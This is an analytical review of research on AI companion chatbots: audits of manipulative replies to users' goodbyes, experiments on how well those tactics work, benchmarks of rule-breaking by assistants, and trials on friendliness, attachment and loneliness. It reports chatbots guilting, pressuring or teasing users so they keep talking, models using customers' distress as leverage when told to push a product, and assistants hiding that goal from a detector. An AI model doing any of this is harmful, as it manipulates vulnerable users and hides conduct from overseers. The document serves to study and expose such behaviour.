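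PolyBuzz tried to keep the user talking in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish never did. The researchers included it as a contrast because its maker is a public benefit corporation focused on wellbeing. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the appeals into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments that they say involved 3,300 US adults. The table compares the audit with two of the experiments. Shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

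| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
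| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | (carries on talking) | 3% | not tested | not tested |

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies at random. One reply was a plain goodbye, and the other five used tactics to keep them talking. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, and the paper reports that it raised engagement by up to 14 times. People who got that reply sent an average of 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye. That is nearly 16 times as many, so the paper's figure seems to count only the increase. The ratio is so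 large because hardly anyone replies to a plain goodbye. The tactic gained about three messages and 82 seconds.

### Why people stayed, and what it cost

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained the chatbot's reply had made them feel. The researchers looked for feelings that the reply had changed and that were associated with staying longer. Curiosity fitted this pattern for the "one more thing" tactic, which withholds something the user can learn only by asking. Under every tactic, anger was associated with more messages and more words but not with more time, as we'd expect if people sent a quick retort and left. One participant wrote, "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment and guilt did not explain why people kept talking.

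A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence that people weren't staying for fun. After a 15-minute chat, the "one more thing" reply raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but enjoyment was 57 with the reply and 58 without it. Results were much the same after a five-minute chat, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship. The evidence that curiosity made people stay is weaker, because the researchers randomised only the replies. Curious participants also tended to expect to enjoy carrying on, which could explain why they stayed.

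Politeness also kept some people talking. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the first experiment's conversations in which the participant had written back. In three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving, so some of the engagement was people trying to leave a second time. In 43%, they were polite about it. When the chatbot described grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again after eight.

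The experiment also had two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave. Most of the tactics also gave participants something to answer, unlike the plain goodbye, so an innocent question, such as whether they had remembered an umbrella, might have prolonged the chat too.

To estimate how much the tactics damage trust, the researchers showed 1,137 people a single exchange from a fictional app. Participants found all five tactics more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Clinging and grabbing made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. "One more thing", the tactic that held people longest, had no detectable effect on either, so it harmed the company least, at least when people read it once. Someone who hears it every night may lose patience, but the experiment didn't test that.

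### From 1,000 conversations to the number affected

Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that may be misleading. Of 1,000 conversations, between 115 and 232 would include a goodbye. If chatbots answered 37.4% of those goodbyes with an appeal to stay, that would happen in 43 to 87 conversations, or roughly 4% to 9%.

But the two rates come from different products. The figures for goodbyes come from Cleverbot, Flourish and a laboratory study, while the 37.4% comes from five other apps, which the audit weighted equally regardless of how many people use them. Flourish is the only app with both rates, and none of its 115 goodbyes per 1,000 conversations would be met with an appeal to stay. For the other apps, the true number of appeals could be higher, since their users may have the long conversations in which goodbyes are common. If half of the 1,000 conversations included a goodbye,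 187 would include an appeal. The number could also be lower if most people use the apps or characters that don't try to keep them talking.

### Scores for general-purpose assistants

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok weren't part of the goodbye audit. Huang and colleagues tested their underlying models on 969 opening messages, some written by real ChatGPT users and some that language models had adapted from real ones. The figures below are for models released in September 2026 and give the share of checks in which a model broke a rule:

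| Model | All messages | Real messages | Adapted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 18.2% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 34% | 39.9% | 30.8% |

(The overall figure for Gemini is a weighted average of the other two.) Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, broke 67.3%. Companies can evidently change this behaviour quickly. They could have trained on these messages, which had been public since May, but Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on longer conversations that the researchers kept secret.

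The 19% score isn't an estimate of how often ordinary replies break a rule, because the researchers chose messages on which older models had misbehaved and tested the models without the system prompts that companies add in their products. Rewording a message without changing its meaning also reversed the verdict in 22% of comparisons, and in 39% for hooks that prolong a conversation. Gaps of a few points on any one rule therefore mean little, though the overall ranking barely changed when models from OpenAI and Google did the judging.

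Even the two best models often failed to make clear that they were AI when a user seemed to treat them as a person. GPT-6 Astra failed 58.9% of those checks and Grok 4.7 failed 53.1%.

Models behave differently when a developer gives them the role of a companion. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models companion roles and had a simulated user press them towards harmful behaviour, including manipulation and control. The share of conversations in which the companion behaved harmfully rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. It rose from 1.2% to 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 3.5% to 8.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 23% to 58% for the open model Qwen3-32B.

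Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each turn had an independent 9.8% risk, 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain a failure, far more than Liao and colleagues found. Their result shows that one-turn tests miss most failures, but not that the risk per turn rises as a conversation continues.

More capable models aren't reliably better or worse. *CogManip* (2026) found the most manipulation in four models that did well on general tests, and suggests that capability may raise the risk. But GPT-5.4 wasn't among the four, even though it ranked above three of them on those tests. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the larger Qwen3 models mostly broke fewer rules than the smaller ones.

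### When warmth helps

Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants were glad to have their companions. The man whose chatbot claimed to share his autism said it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Kaffee and colleagues stress that emotional support matters for wellbeing too. They label replies as reinforcing companionship or keeping boundaries, but a reply can do both. When they tested Claude with a message from a user who felt that only the chatbot understood her, it said it was glad to help and encouraged her to look after her friendships.

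Under Huang and colleagues' stricter code, it is a violation for a chatbot to present itself as able to comfort someone in distress. Readers who think a lonely person should get some comfort will see some of every model's violations as good behavior.

Follow-up questions divide researchers in the same way. Kaffee and colleagues treat them as a way of retaining users when they go beyond what the user needs. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, counts it as a failing that GPT-4.1 asked fewer of them over four weeks, because such questions help distressed people work through a problem instead of brooding on it. A question like "How did your sister take it?" could serve either purpose. Goodbyes are useful to study because the chatbot's response when a user wants to stop is more revealing.

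One can object to a chatbot's false claims without objecting to its warmth. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) argues that a companion chatbot can support someone without claiming that it sometimes feels the same way. That seems right, though some users might miss such claims.

### Did anyone design the phrase?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from Flourish's clean record that such manipulation is a design choice. The record shows that a company can avoid these appeals, but not that the other five companies wanted them. A model might have learned "You're leaving already?" from romantic fiction, from training on users' reactions or from an instruction. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists training data, engagement targets and commercial incentives among the possible causes of harmful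 traits. Chai, which had published its methods for training on engagement, had the lowest rate of these appeals among the five.

Users also shape some of what chatbots say. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. The company hosted the character, but probably nobody there wrote the threat.

Sending a notification is a deliberate decision, even if the language model chooses the words, because the model can't send one unless somebody has built software to trigger it. Other features only look deliberate. A chatbot's reply appears gradually because language models produce text piece by piece, and showing it as it arrives saves the user a wait. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, instead describe this as a design choice that simulates thought.

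The best evidence would come from running the same model with and without the suspected instruction. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with 15 models acting as customer-service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself, then told it to promote the other. Nine open models pushed that other option in 13.9% of replies without the instruction and 54.1% with it. With the instruction, the models also used customers' distress or money troubles as leverage more often. The instruction clearly caused the difference, but a model sometimes pushes an option without being told to.

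Transcripts alone may not show whether a chatbot was instructed to push users or did so spontaneously. Jiang and colleagues tested a detector trained on openly instructed assistants. When they told the assistants to hide their goal, the detector scored 53% at telling the two cases apart, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training it on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%, which is useful for deciding whom to investigate but weak evidence for an accusation.

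To find out whether a company meant its chatbot to keep users from leaving, an investigator would want the system prompt, the character description, the training examples and the results of any A/B tests. An instruction to delay departing users would settle the question, as would evidence that staff had tested different farewells and kept the one that held people longest. De Freitas and colleagues had none of these records, and they leave open how the appeals to stay arose and whether the apps' designers knew how common they were.

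## What weeks of exposure do to attachment and mood

A chatbot that pleads with a departing user may keep them for a few more minutes, but attachment takes longer to form and measure. Two large trials followed people through four weeks of regular conversations. In one, Kirk and colleagues varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend. In the other, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about.

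### Friendliness as a dose

Kirk and colleagues wanted to learn how different levels of relationship-seeking in a chatbot affect people, much as pharmacologists test different doses of a drug. They set the level with a steering vector rather than written instructions, because models follow instructions unevenly and a participant can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If *h* is the original list and *v* is the steering vector, the next layer receives

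*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

The number λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +0.5 they add half the vector, and at +1 they add all of it. At −1 they subtract the vector, which makes the model cold and formal.

To find *v*, they assembled nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a friendly response with a distant one. Software then adjusted *v*, without changing the model, until adding *v* made the friendly responses more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets anyone download.

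In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the chatbot's friendliness rose in even steps with λ. The steering was also hard to override. When simulated users told a steered model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models following written instructions. The unsteered model was also easy to redirect, so the main analysis compares the two friendly versions (λ of 0.5 and 1) with the two distant ones (−0.5 and −1).

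Because the vector also made the model more sycophantic, participants may have grown attached partly to a chatbot that agreed with them.

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned which of the five versions each person got, whether they discussed their personal lives or British government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started stayed to the end, and dropout didn't differ between versions. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session with a chatbot and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

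### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he stopped enjoying years ago.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

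The friendly versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Only about half of that fall came from people tiring of the friendly versions, whose ratings dropped by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people getting used to the distant versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

Wanting, by contrast, increased, with separation distress rising by 1.9 points a week across all versions and somewhat faster with the friendly ones. Separation distress was 6 points higher on average with the friendly versions. The published rates imply that the gap between friendly and distant versions widened by about 0.9 points a week, or less than 3 points over the trial.

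Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a daily task that paid £12 an hour. Losing the paid task might sadden people whatever they thought of the AI. This doesn't bias the comparison between versions, because participants were randomly assigned and all were losing the same income, but it may have contributed to the overall rise.

Many good marriages also become less exciting as attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that people in a deepening relationship should feel better understood over time. Their participants felt less understood each week, and the decline was faster with the friendly versions. Users of the friendly versions still felt more understood over the month than users of the distant ones, by 10 points, so their decline started from a higher level.

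The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't rely on self-reported feelings. At the end of the trial they told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to their chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than those who left at once (66 against 36). But people were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions than to the distant ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

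Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session. Their figure, 2.02, is an odds ratio, and the odds here are the number of people who say goodbye divided by the number who don't. If 44% of people say goodbye after a month, the odds are 44/56, or 0.79. Half of that is 0.39, which corresponds to 28% of people after a single session, so people were about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month. The two groups came from different studies, so something other than exposure could explain part of the difference.

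People who had used the friendly versions also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale. A single session had no detectable effect on this rating a month later. Friendly chatbots may therefore create some of the demand they meet, although the trial measured people's intentions and did not track their later behaviour.

### What people talked about

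The topic of conversation affected people at least as much as the chatbot's manner did on several measures. All the figures below are differences on 100-point scales:

| Outcome | Friendly compared with distant versions | Personal compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no clear difference |
| Helpful | no clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
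| Comfort in confiding | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

On these averages, someone who discussed her marriage with a cold chatbot would come to rely on it more than someone who debated policy with a warm one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reliance score includes whether people acted on the chatbot's advice, and a policy debate doesn't offer much advice to act on. Still, it complicates any plan to prevent reliance by making general-purpose assistants colder, because users would still decide what to confide in them.

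Giving a chatbot memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found it, and only small effects on a few other measures, such as seeing it as a friend. Participants easily noticed the memory, scoring their chatbot 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. Among those whose chatbot had no memory, a friendly version scored 13 points higher on this measure.

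### More friendliness was not always stronger

If friendliness worked like a simple dose, each increase would add a little more attachment. Instead, liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5, then fell at the full dose. To describe such a curve, Kirk and colleagues fitted a cubic equation:

*y* = *a* + *b*λ + *c*λ² + *d*λ³

Here *y* is the outcome and *a* is its level without steering. The *b* term is a straight line that rises with friendliness if *b* is positive. The *c* term depends on λ², which is the same at +1 and −1, so a negative *c* pulls down both extremes. The *d* term has opposite effects on the two sides, so a negative *d* raises the cold end and lowers the warm end. For liking, the researchers found a positive *b* and negative *c* and *d*.

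An invented example with the same pattern of signs is *y* = 50 + 6λ − 3λ² − 4λ³:

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 45 | 46.75 | 50 | 51.75 | 49 |

The curve rises slowly from the cold end, peaks at 0.5 and then falls. A straight line through these points would slope upwards and hide the later drop. Averaging the two friendly doses would also understate the effect of the moderate one.

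Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. A chatbot that gushes or describes its childhood may put people off in the same way. The preliminary study suggests that garbled writing wasn't the cause, since the friendliest version remained about as coherent as the others. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

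The location of the peak matters because companies' models have been getting friendlier. By comparing scores on the same test prompts, the researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at a dose of 0.28, slightly nearer to 0.5 than to 0. Engagement peaked at the same dose as attachment, so a company that adjusted friendliness to maximize engagement would end up near the dose that produces the most attachment, even if nobody there wanted to produce any.

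### One more person in 23

Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over the month, because averages can't show whether the same people who liked it less also wanted it more. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation".

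This last pattern was more common with the friendly versions, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The researchers converted the ratio into a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine that gives how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to show a harmful outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Their answer was 23. The calculation also needs a baseline, meaning the share of people with the distant versions who showed the pattern. The paper's methods section gives the formula but not the baseline, which has to be worked out from the other two numbers. A baseline of 21% fits:

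- The odds with a distant version are 0.21/0.79 = 0.266.
- With a friendly version they are 1.28 × 0.266 = 0.340.
- Odds of 0.340 correspond to a risk of 0.340/1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
- The difference in risk is 4.4 percentage points, and 1/0.044 is about 23.

Rates of 21% and 25% average 23%, which matches the 23.0% of all participants who showed the pattern. A baseline of about 75% would give the same answer, but it can't be right with an overall rate that low.

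About 21 of every 100 people would show the pattern if they used a distant version, and about 25 would if they used a friendly one. Most of those 25 would have shown it with the distant version too.

The figure of 23 is also very uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, checking only for an increase, and got a *p*-value of 0.025. That implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference in risk from about zero to almost 9 percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be anywhere from 12 into the thousands. The evidence is stronger for people who had both a friendly chatbot and personal conversations, as users of companion apps do. Compared with people who debated policy with a distant chatbot, their number needed to harm was 11, which implies that the risk rose from about 18% to 27%.

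The main analysis counted people as harmed if their wanting rose and their liking fell by any amount, so the group could include a man who was slightly sadder and slightly more bored on the last Friday than on the first. Average wanting rose in every version, but average liking fell only in the friendly ones. We should therefore expect more people with friendly versions to show both changes, and the number needed to harm adds little to the averages.

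### Mood, mental health and beliefs about AI

Friendly versions of the chatbots raised people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with distant versions. The benefit wore off over the month.

Friendliness also didn't improve mental health. Before and after the trial, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Friendliness changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10).

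These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average effect over a month unlikely, in either direction. They are weaker evidence against rare harm. If friendliness made 2% of people worse by a full SD, which they would certainly notice, and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD, too little for the trial to distinguish from no effect.

A month of discussing their personal lives left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than a month of discussing policy.

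The trial changed participants' beliefs about AI more than it changed their wellbeing. Friendly versions of the chatbot made AI assistants in general seem more conscious, by 11 points out of 100. They also raised agreement that AI really is conscious, or has capacities such as feeling pleasure and pain, by 5 points, though most participants still thought that it isn't. A single session did not detectably change this second belief. All the versions were the same model with different values of λ, so the chatbot's manner changed people's opinions about AI consciousness, whether or not those opinions were correct.

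### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode and topic. The mode was text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, which was more expressive in tone and wording. The topics were personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked.

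After adjusting for the time people spent, the researchers found that users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than users of text. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less dependent. The differences were tiny, at 0.03 or 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

Adjusting for time also weakens the evidence, because the assignment affected how much time people spent. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.16. A text user who spent six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while a voice user who did the same was ordinary, so comparing them loses the balance that random assignment provides. The trial thus gives little reason to think that voice protects anyone. It also gives no sign that the engaging voice did harm, and OpenAI's *Early methods for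 studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, reports that users of that voice did no worse than the others.

Personal conversations increased reliance in the British trial but reduced emotional dependence in the American one. These results may not conflict, because the trials made different comparisons and measured different outcomes. Kirk and colleagues compared personal conversations with policy debates, while Fang and colleagues compared them with conversations on any topic, which could themselves be personal. Wishing you could ask a chatbot about a problem, a sign of reliance, is also much milder than feeling that you need it, a sign of emotional dependence.

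### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known finding of the MIT trial is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier. They also socialised less, depended on the chatbot more and had more trouble controlling their use of it. But the researchers randomised only the medium and the topic. Participants had to spend about five minutes a day with the chatbot and chose how much longer to stay. Average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28.

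Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses the possibility that lonelier people simply used the chatbot more. But events during the study could still make people both lonelier and more likely to use it. Suppose a participant's boyfriend moves out in the second week. She becomes lonelier, sees fewer of the friends they shared, and spends her evenings talking to ChatGPT. In the data, she looks like someone whom heavy use made lonely. To separate the effect of use from the effect of such events, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by capping some people at five minutes and asking others to use the chatbot for thirty.

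Heavy emotional use also seems to be concentrated in a few people. In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang et al., 2025), OpenAI used software to search nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for signs of empathy, affection or support. The vast majority of conversations contained none. Even among heavy users of voice mode, meaning anyone in the top 1,000 by number of messages on a given day, only a small group expressed emotion in a large share of their conversations. This group was more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

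OpenAI rightly concludes that harm or benefit to so small a group could disappear in an average over all users. Researchers can't tell from the logs which occurred. Someone who spends hours a day confiding in ChatGPT may be worse off for it, or may have had few other people to talk to.

### Attachment and addiction

"Dependence", "attachment" and "addiction" have stricter meanings in psychology than in ordinary conversation. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied the stricter meanings to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that the studies showed meaningful bonds but neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

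In attachment theory, which grew out of research on infants and their parents, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, is distressed by separation from them, turns to them for comfort in trouble, and draws enough security from them to explore the world. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress directly. They also asked whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot between sessions, which is similar to wanting closeness. They did not test whether people turned to the chatbot for comfort in a crisis or felt more secure exploring the world because of it. Participants therefore showed some signs of attachment, but the trial can't establish that they formed the full bond.

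The case for addiction is weaker. Dolan describes problematic use as losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite harm. Researchers can't observe any of this in a trial where people are told to chat for five to ten minutes each weekday. Fang and colleagues did ask about problematic use, and the average score after the first week was near the bottom of the scale. Kirk and colleagues note that higher doses usually deepen addiction, whereas their highest dose put people off. They think heavy use is more likely to do damage by taking time from better things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, adds that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, so some researchers have borrowed criteria from gambling-like disorders or from problematic gaming and social media use.

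Julian De Freitas, who led the study of goodbyes, takes the opposite view on attachment. According to Harvard, he argues that people who use AI companions show all four signs, citing among other evidence a study of 14 Replika users. A study that small can show that such a bond is possible, but not how common it is. Impram and Szabo's team did not claim to have found every relevant study, and they had lost the records of their original search. They also covered everything from animal-like care robots to modern chatbots. Their conclusion is about what researchers have demonstrated, so De Freitas could still be right about some users of companion apps.

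Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that, after a month, ordinary people who used a friendly chatbot were a little sadder to lose it and a little keener to find another. "Dependence" is too strong a word for this effect in the population they studied.

### No one went without

Neither trial assigned anyone to stop using chatbots. Kirk and colleagues came closest by comparing the month-long group with people who had one session. Those who had discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, by 0.09 SD, while those who had discussed their personal lives were about the same as that group. The confidence interval printed for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on it, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The researchers suggest that personal conversations did no direct damage but took up time that people could have spent in more beneficial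 ways.

That may be so, but participants were not randomly assigned to the studies. The month-long group also had a paid task every weekday, which could improve someone's mood by itself. The others gave up only the study's chatbot and could presumably still use other chatbots in their own time.

In the American trial, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. For the same reason, the trial would not show any harm that all its versions of ChatGPT did equally.

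## Loneliness and relationships with other people

Psychologists define loneliness as the gap between the company people have and the company they want. A chatbot could narrow that gap by providing company. It could also widen it by replacing time with other people or by leading users to expect more of their friends.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The best evidence that chatbots ease loneliness comes from experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In April 2023 they assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. Before and afterwards, the workers rated statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale:

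| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, most of them on one confusing question. Including the people who got that question wrong didn't change the conclusions.

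The researchers conclude that the companion worked about as well as a person and better than YouTube. The second claim is less well supported, because they tested each group against its own starting point and the YouTube group's drop just missed statistical significance. The companion's advantage over YouTube, calculated from their published statistics, was 3.7 points (95% confidence interval about −1 to 8), so chance could explain it. Its advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, though sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone is easy to improve on.

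A later experiment tested whether a chatbot's design affects loneliness by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. The caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that avoided personal talk lowered it by 2.1. A third chatbot, which could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units, made no detectable difference. Participants felt more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 against 25 out of 100), and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains most of the companion's advantage. The gap between a companion app and ChatGPT is probably smaller, because real assistants are warmer than the one in the experiment, which displayed "Processing your request, please wait" while it wrote.

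Asking people about loneliness before a chat might affect the result by making them think about being lonely. So in a final experiment, with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. Users of the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for users of the grammar-and-arithmetic chatbot.

### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also followed 314 people who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and 362 who only answered daily questions about loneliness. Each chat lowered loneliness by an average of 5.9 points. The drop was largest on the first day and similar on the other six. After their chats, users were less lonely than the control group, although the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

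These comparisons all use loneliness scores from just after a chat. Before their chats, users averaged 36.6 over the week. The control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. So people who chatted every day don't seem to have started the next session any less lonely than people who never chatted. Loneliness fell in both groups over the week, which the researchers suggest may be because the daily check-ins felt caring. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor interviewed about the research by the journalist Chana Schoenberger, calls the benefit "momentary relief", which seems right.

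Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether daily conversations reduce loneliness over time. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI built to be an ideal friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%.

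A fellow student has an advantage over even the most supportive chatbot, because she may turn up in the same lecture. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. This is compatible with the high scores for feeling heard in the earlier experiments, since someone can feel heard during a conversation and still be aware an hour later that nobody knows how her week is going.

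Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on the student trial, compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She would eat chips if she were starving and had nothing else, but wouldn't let them replace meals. In one experiment, though, her team found that people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation with someone were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something irrelevant.

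### Two weeks without AI

All these experiments gave people a chatbot to talk to, but the trial by Zhao and colleagues asked people who already used chatbots to stop for either two weeks or one day. It ran between May and July 2026, and everyone in it had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

The results are surprising because few of these users were looking for companionship. When asked what they used ChatGPT for most often, 84.4% said productivity. The table shows how the two-week group changed relative to the one-day group. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

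| Outcome | Difference (SD) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The researchers state in their summary that the break increased the time people spent socialising. The average increase over the fortnight could be due to chance. The evidence for an effect is that the gap between the groups widened from day to day, as did the gap in the number of interactions.

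People's emotional state and broader wellbeing did not detectably change. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed results.

Two weeks after the break ended, the abstainers were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD. This larger estimate is not enough to conclude that the benefit had grown, because each estimate lies inside the other's 95% confidence interval. The *p*-values imply intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD for the first estimate and 0.03 to 0.30 SD for the second.

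It is also unclear why the benefit lasted, because participants were free to use AI again. The abstainers reported using it less than the control group did, but ChatGPT usage data shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps people who had started having lunch with a colleague kept doing so. The follow-up can't confirm this, because it measured mood, loneliness and AI use but did not measure social contact again.

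### How much weight the trial can bear

Participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel closer to people and answered accordingly. The control group's one-day break reduces this problem but does not remove it. Mood did not change, which is some evidence against exaggeration, since people who exaggerated the benefits would probably have reported feeling happier too.

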